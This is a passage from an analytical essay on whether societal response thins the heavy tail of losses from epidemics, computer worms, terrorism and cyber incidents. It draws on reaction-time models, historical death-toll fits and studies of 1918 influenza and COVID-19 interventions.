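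The pattern of delays can matter more than their average. The table compares four patterns with a three-day doubling time. The mean reaction time is seven days in the first three rows.

| Chance that someone stops an event still growing | Events that grow a thousandfold | Events that grow a millionfold | Tail of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the time elapsed | 0.00006% | Practically none | Thinner than a power law |
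| Stays the same each day | 1.4% | 0.02% | Power law, α = 0.62 |
| Falls as time passes | 3.6% | 1.1% | Heavier than any power law |
| Reaches certainty by day 14 | None | None | Truncated at 25-fold |

The third row assumes that the chance of a reaction time longer than t days is (1 + t/7)^(−2). This pattern arises if some events are much harder to detect than others, since those still unnoticed after a month are mostly the hard ones. If just 1 percent of events have a mean reaction time of thirty days and the rest have a mean of three, the overall mean rises only from 3 to 3.3 days, but thousandfold growth becomes about eighty times more common.

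The chance of a response may also rise with the damage. *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory* (Trapman and Bootsma, 2008) models an epidemic in which health workers have the same chance per day of detecting each infectious person, so detection becomes more likely as more people are infectious. The number of people infectious at the first detection follows a geometric distribution, which has a thin tail. For example, if nobody recovers and the next event is always 99 times more likely to be another infection than the first detection, about 100 people are infectious at detection on average. The chance that more than 1,000 are infectious is 0.004 percent.

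This is the best case for the claim that response thins the tail of losses, but detection is only the first stage of a response. If the time between detection and effective action has an exponential tail, losses again follow a power law in the tail. When several stages each have exponential delays, the slowest stage determines the tail exponent. Speeding up the others reduces the damage but does not make the tail thinner. A country with excellent surveillance can still have a heavy tail of losses if its government sometimes takes weeks to act on a warning.

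### How quickly defenders must contain a worm

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated efforts to contain a computer worm based on Code-Red v2, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. Each infected machine probed ten random internet addresses a second, which implies that the number of infections initially doubled about every 14 minutes.

"Internet Quarantine: Requirements for Containing Self-Propagating Code" simulates defences against computer worms, varying their reaction time, their strategy and the networks that take part. One strategy, blacklisting, blocks traffic from machines known to be infected. The other, content filtering, blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code. For a worm like Code Red, the target was to keep infections below 1 percent of vulnerable machines for 24 hours in at least 95 percent of simulated outbreaks.

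If every machine took part, blacklisting met this target only when the reaction time was under 20 minutes. An infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to infect another, so if it is blocked sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average. Content filtering could start as late as two hours after the outbreak began and still meet the target, because one description of the worm is enough to block every copy.

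| Probes per second from each infected machine | Initial doubling time | Latest start for content filtering | Doublings before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 2 hours | 9 |
| 100 | 83 seconds | 18 minutes | 13 |
| 1,000 | 8 seconds | 2 minutes | 15 |

The doubling times and numbers of doublings follow from the simulation's settings. The faster worms have more doublings available mainly because the target is looser. Moore and colleagues call a worm well contained if it infects at most 10 percent of vulnerable machines. Otherwise, the time available shrinks roughly in proportion to the doubling time.

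The figures above assume that every machine starts filtering at once. With a two-hour reaction time, the Code-Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when customer networks in 75 percent of the internet's separately run parts filtered traffic. Filtering by the 40 largest internet service providers kept infections below 5 percent of vulnerable machines, because so much traffic crosses those providers' networks.

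The 100 largest providers could block 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but even that failed to contain faster worms. A simulated worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18 percent of vulnerable machines within a day, even when filtering began in under a second. It kept spreading along the few open paths, and infected machines stayed infected. A guaranteed reaction time therefore caps the damage only if the response stops growth. If the response merely slows growth, someone must repair the machines before the worm finishes spreading. During the real Code-Red epidemic, patching most machines took sixteen days.

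The simulations model the internet of 2001 and worms that choose targets at random, so the exact times are out of date. They also leave out attackers who adapt to the defence. Briesemeister, Porras and Tiwari (2005) checked every possible sequence of infections in very small model networks in *Model Checking of Worm Quarantine and Counter-Quarantine under a Group Defense*. They proved that their defence met some guarantees but found sequences that violated others, and a well-designed worm could exploit those sequences.

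### Harm that stays hidden while it grows

All these responses depend on somebody noticing the event. Caution and government action often follow visible harm, which can lag far behind infection. If infections double every Td days and harm appears L days after infection, total infections so far outnumber those that have caused visible harm by a factor of 2^(L/Td).

Suppose a disease kills people three weeks after infection and cases double every three days. Even if all transmission stops on the day of the hundredth death, 12,800 people will eventually die, because infections have doubled seven times in the preceding three weeks. The toll is the same whether the disease kills 1 percent or 50 percent of those infected, much as in the plateau model of Weitz and colleagues.

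If the delay is sixty days, however, infections double twenty times, growing about a millionfold, before the first deaths appear. In a country of 100 million people, the disease runs out of people to infect before the hundredth death. The death toll is then proportional to the infection fatality ratio again, which is why the HIV-like virus that Sumner's reader imagined was a good counterexample.

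Even a shorter hidden period makes an epidemic harder to control. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, study isolating people with symptoms and tracing their contacts, which both require health workers to recognise the symptoms. Pellis and colleagues explain why R0 can mislead about how hard a disease is to control. If R0 is 4 but people transmit the disease only after symptoms begin, isolating the sick can achieve the 75 percent cut in transmission needed to stop it. If R0 is 2 but most transmission occurs before symptoms, stopping the disease without rapid testing may require quarantining apparently healthy people. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* likewise finds that control generally becomes harder the longer people transmit before symptoms.

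Delays also cause problems for governments that try to hold infections at a chosen level by tightening and loosening restrictions, because they are reacting to an earlier state of the epidemic and so tend to tighten and relax too late. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) proves that such a policy becomes unstable when the delay is too long compared with the infectious period. Casella puts the practical limit on the delay at about a quarter of the doubling time, which is 18 hours if cases double every three days, but test results alone could take a week.

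Early, strong suppression avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need fine adjustment. Faster measurement also helps. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* reports simulations in which reducing the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 lowered total cases by 80 percent, with slightly lighter restrictions on average.

Any response that waits for visible harm will start late if the threat spreads unnoticed. An attacker can cause this delay on purpose, for example with malicious software that spreads quietly through many machines before it damages any of them. Moore and colleagues warn that worms disguised as normal traffic might defeat most practical methods of detection. The remedy is to look for infections before they cause harm, by testing people without symptoms or searching networks for intruders.

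### If attack and response speed up by different factors

If technology makes an attack a times faster and the response b times faster, damage goes through a/b times as many doublings before the response. If reaction times are exponentially distributed, the tail exponent is multiplied by b/a. If both speed up equally, the distribution of damage does not change. For example, when damage doubles every three days and the mean reaction time is also three days, the tail exponent is 1.44 and 0.005 percent of events grow a thousandfold. If attacks then become four times faster and responses only twice as fast, the exponent falls to 0.72 and the share of events that grow a thousandfold rises to 0.7 percent.

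Speeding up responses as much as attacks may be hard, because people have to carry out or approve some parts of a response. In a hypothetical three-day response, engineers take two days to find and fix a flaw, and managers take one day to approve a shutdown. If AI makes both the attack and the engineering ten times faster but approval still takes a day, the response takes 1.2 days. Damage that would have doubled once during the original response now doubles four times during the faster one. Moore and colleagues note a similar change with computer worms, which spread many orders of magnitude faster than earlier viruses that needed human help, while repairs went on at about the same pace.

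Biology may be more favourable to defenders, because a pathogen still needs time to multiply in each person before it can spread to the next, while better technology could shorten the time needed to develop tests and vaccines. But attackers can start an epidemic in many places at once. A thousand simultaneous releases give it about the same head start as ten doublings, without making the pathogen spread any faster.

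A guaranteed maximum reaction time also gives less protection when damage grows faster. With a 14-day limit, damage can grow about 25-fold if it doubles every three days, but about 16,000-fold if it doubles every day.

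## What the records of epidemics, terrorist attacks and cyber losses show

If a response sometimes comes late by chance, damage can follow a power law. If the response becomes much more effective once an event passes some size, there should be fewer huge events than expected from the smaller ones. Researchers have looked for this shortage of huge events in records of deaths from epidemics and terrorist attacks and of losses from cyberattacks.

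### The deadliest epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb analyzed epidemic deaths using extreme value theory, which fits a curve only to events above a threshold, because the many small events are weak evidence about the few huge ones. Their threshold of about 200,000 deaths left 25 of the 72 epidemics in their data. They estimated a tail exponent of 0.62, which would make the average death toll infinite if there were no limit on how many people an epidemic could kill.

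The world's population does bound it, so before fitting they stretched the scale with what they call a dual transformation:

z = L − H·ln((H − x)/(H − L)).

Here x is the recorded death toll, L is the smallest toll considered and H is the world's population, 7.7 billion. The formula barely changes any toll in the record. It raises the toll of the Black Death, the deadliest epidemic in the data, from 137.5 to 138.7 million. But it turns 7 billion deaths into about 18 billion, and the death of everyone into infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fitted an unbounded power law to the stretched values and then converted back into deaths. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the record. The recorded average is lower because it leaves out epidemics that are possible under the fitted curve but haven't happened yet.

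The exponent is estimated from only 25 epidemics, and the reported standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so the data don't establish that it is below 1. The estimate stayed below 1 when the researchers changed every death toll at random by up to 20 percent, and when they separately dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. Those checks address errors in the data but not the small number of epidemics. The errors may also be much larger than 20 percent, since the paper's table puts the Plague of Justinian at 25 to 100 million deaths and the 1918 influenza at 17 to 100 million.

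### A log-normal fits about as well

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits them about as well as a power law. On logarithmic axes, a log-normal curves gently downwards, whereas a power law is a straight line. The log-normal fitted the whole record from 1,000 deaths upwards, while a power law fitted acceptably only above about 33,000 deaths, with an exponent of 0.34. The exponent rose to 0.45 when the threshold was raised to 364,000 deaths and passed 1 at the highest thresholds, as expected if the true curve bends.

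A power law fits the 21 deadliest epidemics adequately, and a log-normal does not fit them significantly better. But when Corral simulated data from a log-normal, a power law usually looked adequate for the largest values in those data too. The record therefore contains a hint of a gradual bend, but not enough evidence to confirm it.

The table shows what these fits imply for very large epidemics. The last fit is a power law with α = 0.3 above 33,000 deaths, tempered at θ = 100 million. It is an illustration that nobody has proposed.

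| Fit to the 72 epidemics | Over 100 million deaths, per 1,000 epidemics | Over 5 billion deaths, per 1,000 epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Power law bounded by world population, α = 0.62 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 16 | 1 |
| Power law, α = 0.34 (Corral) | 38 | 10 |
| Log-normal (Corral) | 16 | 0.6 |
| Tempered power law, α = 0.3, θ = 100 million | 20 | Practically none |
| Actual record | 14 (one epidemic in 72) | None |

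The tempered curve matches the record well. Of the 43 epidemics above 33,000 deaths, it predicts that 25 killed at least 200,000 people (25 did), 15 killed at least a million (18 did) and 7 killed at least 10 million (6 did). Yet it makes an epidemic that kills 5 billion people essentially impossible, while the other curves give a probability of between 0.6 and 10 in a thousand.

This log-normal is so wide that it still gives catastrophes substantial probability, so the choice between it and a power law matters less than one might expect from the dispute. When COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral calculated the average final toll of epidemics that reach a million deaths. It was about 109 million under the log-normal and infinite under the power law. He regarded this as a mathematical exercise, and warned that the risk from a log-normal tail can be enormous. For societal response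 to make the risk of the worst epidemics negligible, the tail would have to fall much faster than a log-normal's does.

Corral also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law, based on societal response. When an epidemic grows large, societies intervene and R falls towards 1, the value at which simple contagion models produce a tail exponent of 0.5. So response can stop an epidemic from infecting nearly everyone and still leave the distribution of death tolls heavy-tailed.

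### What happens near the limit

Corral later criticised the dual transformation itself in *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024). The transformation moves nearly all the probability that an unbounded power law would place above the world's population to just below it, although Cirillo and Taleb had described its effect as a smooth limit. With the exponent of 0.62, it makes epidemics that kill more than 90 percent of humanity about nine times as common as under a power law that stops at the world's population. Corral sees no physical reason for this concentration of probability.

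Other assumptions are just as arbitrary, and they give very different averages. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, Corral's simplified version of the Cirillo–Taleb calculation gives an average of 26.5 million deaths. A power law with a sharp limit at the world's population gives 18.3 million, and one tempered at 80 million deaths gives 2.7 million. The versions bounded at the world's population are nearly identical up to about a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1 percent chance of including one that large. Corral concludes that calculating an average from such a record is pointless, because the result depends mostly on the choice of model.

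He expects the true limit to be well below the world's population. In the contagion models he considers, the size of the largest outbreaks grows more slowly than the population that could be infected, and people aren't spread evenly over the Earth. To estimate the limit, researchers would need to know where the victims of each epidemic lived, so that they could see how death tolls grow with the area and population considered. The historical data don't include those locations.

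### Deaths per year since 1600

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the population limit by studying intensity, which is deaths per year divided by the world's population. Intensity has no upper bound because an epidemic can be arbitrarily short. In 182 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 with known durations and death tolls, they found that intensity had a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71. Changing each recorded intensity at random by up to 50 percent made little difference.

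They left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, to study how diseases spread without these. But people in those centuries fled infected cities, imposed quarantines and, in 1918, closed schools. The data therefore show roughly what the tail looks like when societies respond without much effective medicine, and it is heavy. They can't show how much heavier it would have been without any response.

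Intensity can also fall when a response fails to reduce total deaths. A measure that only slows an epidemic may spread the same number of deaths over more years.

The extreme estimates again depend on extrapolation. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues assumed that a vaccine or treatment would take a year to arrive. They estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity before then would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. Such a pandemic would have to be about 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in their record. If tempering began at about nine times the intensity of 1918, the average time between such pandemics would be about 20,000 times longer, and the historical record would look much the same.

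### Deaths or shares of the population

Cirillo and Taleb also rescaled each death toll to the modern population, because 100 million deaths were a quarter of humanity in the fourteenth century but would be just over 1 percent today. The Black Death's toll becomes 2.7 billion and the Plague of Justinian's 2.2 billion. The toll of the 1918 influenza, the largest since 1600 on this measure, becomes 194 million.

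Measured this way, the record contains two events in the range that worries biosecurity researchers. Anyone who believes that a bend begins at 100 million deaths today must therefore think either that absolute numbers matter more than shares or that modern societies can stop plagues that medieval ones could not. The second claim is plausible for plague, which antibiotics can treat, but it gets only weak support from the absence of any epidemic since 1600 that killed a quarter of humanity. If two such epidemics in about 2,450 years reflect a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in the last 420 years was 71 percent.

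Corral questions the rescaling, since the population of Greece may be more relevant to the Plague of Athens than the population of the world. He also shows that the list is incomplete. It includes eleven epidemics since 2008 but only one between 750 and 1450, the Black Death, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics he found with more than 10,000 deaths. Historians are more likely to have recorded huge epidemics than large ones, which makes the tail look heavier than it was. Dropping epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct this bias.

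### Terrorist attacks

The terrorism record is much larger. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* analyses 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2006 and finds a power law above about 12 deaths, with a tail exponent of 1.38. (Papers on terrorism usually quote an exponent that is 1 higher, because they describe the frequency of attacks of exactly a given size.) Because the tail exponent is above 1, larger attacks together add less to the total number of deaths than smaller ones.

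*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) tests for tempering in the same kind of data, by checking whether an exponential cutoff makes a power law fit significantly better. For terrorist attacks it doesn't (p = 0.70). The cutoff clearly improves the fit for forest fires, and both data sets have a little over 500 events in the tail, so a data set of this size can reveal a cutoff. The terrorism result is therefore meaningful, but only for sizes up to the largest attack observed, which killed 2,749 people in New York on 11 September 2001. The test finds no cutoff for wars either (p = 0.19), but with only 70 wars in the tail, it could easily have missed one.

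The New York attack killed more than five times as many people as the next deadliest, so anyone who had treated the second-deadliest attack as an upper limit would have been badly wrong. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the New York attack was an outlier. They removed it from the data, fitted curves to the remaining attacks, and estimated the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007. A power law gave 30 to 35 percent, a stretched exponential 19 percent and a log-normal 11 percent. All three curves fitted the data, although the stretched exponential and log-normal eventually fall faster than any power law.

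Other patterns in the data offer little sign that response thins the tail. The number of deadly attacks recorded each year rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8 percent. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attacks were rarer but had a heavier tail. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* puts the exponent for deaths and injuries combined at 1.02 there and 1.51 elsewhere. If police and emergency services in rich countries were especially good at limiting the largest attacks, we would expect a lighter tail there. But terrorists may save their most ambitious plots for rich countries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of response.

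These fits treat attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that statisticians who discussed Clauset and Woodard's paper questioned this assumption. Attackers copy one another and governments tighten security after large attacks, so the uncertainty is probably greater than the estimates imply.

### Cyber losses

Most fits to cyber losses produce exponents below 1. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data an incident exposed, and it was the same across types and sizes of organisation. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites later studies that found exponents of 0.6 to 0.7.

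The newest fit, in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), uses insurance claims. The researchers began with 24 cyber events over 30 years that each cost at least a billion dollars. They then used a language model to extract smaller events, which they call "kittens", from claims made between 2020 and 2024. Claims don't show the total cost to the economy, so the researchers estimated it from the number of victims. A power law was plausible, and events were five to seven times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, which implies an exponent between 0.70 and 0.85.

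Henderson and colleagues then extrapolated to an event 100 times larger than the largest of 2020–2024. They expect such an event about once every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion, which is about what Halstead and Righetti estimate for worst-case versions of the 2017 worms. The extrapolation assumes that the power law holds for two more orders of magnitude and that five years of claims are a good guide to the next two centuries.

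The closest thing to evidence of a cutoff comes from *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), a study of data breaches caused by hacking since 2014. A power law with a hard upper limit fitted the largest breaches well, but so did a log-normal distribution, which has no limit, and the data were not enough to tell them apart. According to the paper, a limit must exist, probably at tens of billions of records, and breaches of more than a billion had already happened.

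That limit exists because hackers can't steal more records than there are, so it doesn't show whether defenders react in time. It applies to the number of records stolen, not to financial losses, which depend on what the attackers do with the data or with the machines they control. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest possible loss grows faster than the size of the organisation, so the limit may rise as companies collect more data.

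### Projecting to 5 billion deaths

The estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that about 14 in every million biological attacks would kill more than 5 billion people depends on two things that the data can't supply, one of which is a reliable exponent. Their figure of 0.5 matches the one for chemical and biological attacks in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, which is probably where they got it. That exponent is based on the combined deaths and injuries from just 19 attacks. The largest, the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground, accounts for 5,012 of the casualties, which the paper describes as too high. Sarin is also a nerve gas and can't spread from person to person, so the attack is weak evidence of how far an engineered disease might spread.

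The other is the assumption that the same power law holds from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills most of humanity. The table shows how the result changes with each. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 are one standard error below and above the estimate.

| Assumption | Attacks killing over 5 billion, per million attacks |
|---|---|
| α = 0.3 | 1,200 |
| α = 0.5 (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | 14 |
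| α = 0.7 | 0.2 |
| α = 0.5, tempered at 1 billion deaths | 0.1 |
| α = 0.5, tempered at 100 million deaths | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |

Uncertainty about the exponent changes the estimate by a factor of several thousand. Tempering at 100 million deaths multiplies the estimate by e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², which would make a serious risk negligible. But tempering would make attacks that kill a thousand people only 0.001 percent rarer, so researchers can neither confirm it nor rule it out from the record.

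Millett and Snyder-Beattie make a similar calculation for wars. An exponent of 0.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. That exponent comes from better data, but the extrapolation still goes far beyond the deadliest war on record.

The extremely small number in the last row shouldn't reassure anyone by itself, because the tempering assumption could be wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance that the pure power law is right instead, the overall estimate is 0.14 per million attacks, and nearly all of that comes from the 1 percent chance. Using tempering to dismiss the risk therefore requires being very confident that societal response becomes overwhelming at that scale.

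### Past responses are already in the data

Recorded death tolls already include the effects of societal response, because people fled from plagues, cities imposed quarantines and police arrested plotters. Reducing an estimate from a historical power law to account for societal response would therefore count the response twice. Clauset and Woodard interpret their own estimates this way, as probabilities given the prevention and mitigation that actually took place.

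A power law already implies that something stops most large events from becoming much larger. With an exponent of 0.62, 35 percent of epidemics that reach any given size stop before they double, and 89 percent of those that kill as many people as the Black Death stop before they reach 5 billion deaths. Epidemics stop because of societal response, a shortage of people left to infect, and luck, and the data can't separate these causes. Anyone arguing for a thinner tail has to show that these limits become stronger beyond the sizes observed, or that they are stronger now than in the past.

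Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 was, with lockdowns and contact tracing, occurs about every 59 years. They then suppose that it would have been eight times as deadly without those measures, and calculate that an event of that intensity occurs every 209 years. This mixes two different measures, because it compares COVID-19 without a response to historical epidemics whose recorded intensity includes the effect of any response. If earlier societies also reduced their death tolls, diseases with the potential to be that deadly arise more often than every 209 years.

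It is reasonable to adjust these data for better modern responses, but the adjustment should also include changes that have increased the danger. Most of the period they cover predates vaccines, antibiotics and genetic sequencing, as well as air travel, cities of 20 million people and the ability to engineer a pathogen. Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about every 400 years, compared with every 91 years around 1918. They assume that the distribution of intensity has stayed the same, so the improvement comes entirely from fewer recorded epidemics. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible within decades, the interval would fall to 127 years.

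An attacker could also choose a disease that spreads unnoticed for weeks. Estimates of the damage based on the historical record would then be too low, because people had visible warning of most recorded epidemics.

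## Comparisons of places that faced the same epidemic

An epidemic's death toll depends on both how dangerous the disease was and how well people responded. Comparing places that faced the same disease at about the same time holds the disease roughly constant. If influenza reached two cities within a few weeks of each other and one lost half as many people as the other, a difference in the virus is unlikely to explain the gap.

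Factors other than the response could also explain why some places had fewer deaths. Places differ in the age of their population, wealth, crowding, past exposure to similar diseases and how carefully they count deaths. A city that the disease reaches late has time to prepare, so its prompt response may be due to luck. Rising deaths can also lead governments to impose restrictions, which can make useful measures look harmful.

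### American cities in 1918

The autumn wave of the 1918 influenza is the most studied case. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) counted about 115,000 excess deaths in 43 cities over 24 weeks, or 500 per 100,000 people. Every city closed schools, banned public gatherings or isolated the sick at some point. The research therefore compares the timing and duration of these measures, but does not compare cities that acted with cities that took no action.

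Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch examined 19 kinds of measure in 17 cities during the 1918 influenza pandemic. Cities that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50 percent lower than cities that did not, according to the study's abstract, as quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Public health interventions during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007). Total deaths in the cities that acted early were only about 20 percent lower, and that difference was less statistically certain.

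In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Bootsma and Ferguson (2007) fitted an epidemic model to 16 cities. They found that the most effective measures, in San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City, reduced transmission by up to 30 to 50 percent. Total deaths fell by 10 to 30 percent in the most successful cities, according to CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007).

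Markel and colleagues measured reaction time directly, as the number of days between a city's death rate reaching twice its normal level and the city's first control measure. New York acted 11 days before that point, and St. Paul acted 35 days after it. Among cities that acted in under a week, the median death rate was 68 per 100,000 people in the peak week and 451 over the whole period. Among slower cities, the medians were 126 and 580. The faster cities' medians were 46 percent lower for the peak week and 22 percent lower for the whole period, much as in the other two studies. The agreement adds only limited support, because all three teams studied the same epidemic in many of the same cities.

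Individual cities often did not fit the pattern. Grand Rapids waited 17 days and had the lowest death rate, 211 per 100,000, while Pittsburgh waited seven days and had the highest, 807.

In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020), the economist Robert Barro tried to deal with reverse causation by using distance from Boston to isolate policy differences that did not result from a city's own death toll. The wave began around Boston, so more distant cities had more warning, and they tended to keep measures in force for longer. Across 45 cities, about 47 extra days of measures (counting a day twice if two kinds were in force) lowered the ratio of the peak week's deaths to the average week's from 4.6 to about 3.5. Total deaths fell by only about 8 percent, which Barro could not distinguish from zero.

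This result does not strongly contradict the earlier studies. Its margin of error runs from a 23 percent reduction in total deaths to a 6 percent increase, so it does not rule out a 20 percent reduction. Barro also cautions that distance may predict policy too weakly to give a reliable estimate for total deaths.

### Why peaks fell more than totals

Measures that slow an epidemic leave more people susceptible, and the disease can return when the measures end. School closures and bans on gatherings lasted 36 days on average in Barro's data. Many cities had a second peak, but Markel and colleagues found no city where it came while the first measures were still in force. Hatchett and colleagues found that cities with a mild first wave were at greater risk of a severe second one.

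Nobody had an effective influenza vaccine in 1918, so temporary measures could at best reduce infections to the herd immunity threshold. If R0 was 2, they could at most have cut the share of a city infected from 80 percent to 50, a reduction of 37.5 percent. A reduction of 10 to 30 percent is a large part of that maximum.

It isn't certain that official measures caused the reduction. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist quoted by CIDRAP News, objected that people often don't do what officials recommend, and that nobody will ever know what they did in 1918. Hatchett replied that the outcome matters more than whether official measures or private caution produced it. He is right when the question is whether societies limit damage, since both are forms of response. Bootsma and Ferguson's analysis suggests that people did reduce their contacts as deaths mounted.

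*Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* argues that influenza spread too fast for the measures to slow it much, and that isolation may instead have saved lives by protecting patients from the bacteria that caused fatal pneumonia. If so, the 1918 figures are a poor guide to a virus that kills without bacterial infection.

The records are also disputed. The historian John Barry, in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), challenged researchers' descriptions of the two cities' measures. According to the economist Robert Barro, Barry doubted that New York ever seriously enforced its quarantine. Barro therefore reran his own analysis as if New York had imposed no quarantine, and his results barely changed. Outside the United States, *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures*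 reports that closures and isolation had no obvious effect in Edmonton, Canada, and that similar measures in Lomé, in what is now Togo, failed to keep influenza from becoming established.

### Islands that closed their ports

Some Pacific islands kept the 1918 influenza out. The best-known comparison is between American Samoa and Western Samoa, which lie less than 100 kilometres apart and have close cultural ties. New Zealand, which governed Western Samoa, allowed the ship *Talune* to dock there with infected passengers. About 22 percent of Western Samoa's population died, according to the New Zealand government's later apology, quoted by the public health group PHCC. American Samoa had no deaths from the pandemic.

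American Samoa's governor, John Poyer, received no official warning from Washington. Retro Report's *American Samoa Dodged a Pandemic in 1918. Here's What We Learned* explains that he and his staff learned of the danger from press reports and had a plan ready by the time Western Samoa was in trouble. The authorities in Western Samoa knew much less about the danger.

The difference between a fifth of the population dying and nobody dying is far too large for crowding or age to explain. But *Paradise Locked* attributes American Samoa's success partly to its isolation, its limited trade and a colonial government with absolute power. Few countries could have done the same. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 11 jurisdictions and found that strict quarantine had apparently delayed or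 excluded the disease in four. Most maritime quarantines elsewhere failed. According to *Back to the Future*, countries imposed them after the virus had arrived, or infected travellers without symptoms got through.

Delay saved lives in some places even without a vaccine. Australia's quarantine held until around the end of 1918. Barro reports that influenza then killed 0.3 percent of Australians by 1920, compared with 0.7 percent of New Zealanders and an average of 1.4 percent across 48 countries. Influenza reached American Samoa in 1926 as a new strain, and *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918-1919 influenza pandemic* (2012) finds that later epidemics there infected many people but killed very few. Extremely isolated islands such as Niue and Rotuma also escaped the 1918 pandemic, but later influenza epidemics killed more than 3 percent of their people, probably in part because they had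 so little previous exposure.

Samoa and Tonga closed their borders in 2020 and avoided large COVID-19 outbreaks until 2022, after most adults had been vaccinated. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* was therefore too pessimistic in concluding that air travel had made timely quarantine unrealistic for most Pacific islands by 2009.

A quarantine that keeps a disease out of a place prevents the entire loss there, but one that leaks may prevent very little. If quarantine succeeds in a third of places, however deadly the disease is, losses above any given size become a third less common. The tail exponent stays the same, and the places where quarantine fails are no better off. Quarantine would make the tail thinner only if it succeeded more often against the deadliest diseases than against milder ones.

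### COVID-19 and the timing of caution

COVID-19 produced much better data on behaviour than earlier epidemics had. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone records of visits to more than 2 million US businesses to compare places in the same commuting area that were under different state or county orders. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 points of that. People began staying away before the orders took effect, and they stayed away more in counties that had reported more deaths.

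This is good evidence that behavioural feedback is real and mostly voluntary, at least in a rich country in the first months of an epidemic. It doesn't show that governments matter little, because the study measured shopping trips, not infections, and official warnings may have caused much of the fear.

Voluntary caution also helps to explain why COVID-19 deaths per person varied more than a hundredfold between countries during the first two years of the pandemic, even though government restrictions were similarly strict on average. Lim, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes* that countries differed mainly in how many deaths it took to make them act, a sensitivity they call "responsiveness".

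Their model is close to that of Weitz and colleagues, in which people become more cautious as the death rate rises, until R settles near 1. Every country then eventually has to cut transmission by roughly the same amount, so average restrictions are similar across countries. Each country's death rate stays near the level at which it acted, so it remains higher in countries that waited.

Lim and colleagues estimated the daily death rate at which people and governments halved transmission in each of 136 countries. The median was 0.09 deaths per million, and the middle 90 percent of countries ranged from 0.003 to 2.67, a factor of almost 900. In a country of 100 million people with an R0 of 3, deaths would level off at 18 a day at the median threshold and at more than 500 a day at the top of that range.

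Lim and colleagues then tested whether responsiveness up to March 2021 predicted deaths over the next six months. In the 46 countries with the most usable data, an increase of one standard deviation in responsiveness was associated with about 65 percent fewer deaths, with a margin of error from 18 to 85 percent. National income, hospital beds and the strictness of policy had no clear effect. They calculate that if every country had been as responsive as the top tenth, the global death toll over the first two years would have been nearly ten times lower.

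That figure deserves some scepticism. The model estimates responsiveness from each country's own cases and deaths, so anything that keeps reported deaths low for a long time, such as poor record-keeping, can look like responsiveness and appear to predict low deaths. The main result held when the researchers used estimates of true deaths instead of reported ones, but this check does not address other lasting differences, such as how often people meet indoors. Responsiveness also left most of the variation between countries unexplained.

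Macedo and Lee (2025) point out in *In Covid's Wake* that US states with longer lockdowns did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines arrived. If people become more careful as deaths rise, we would expect this even if reducing contact works well, because people in states with fewer rules would have reduced contact on their own. The result is still evidence that the longer lockdowns added little.

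### Buying time for a vaccine

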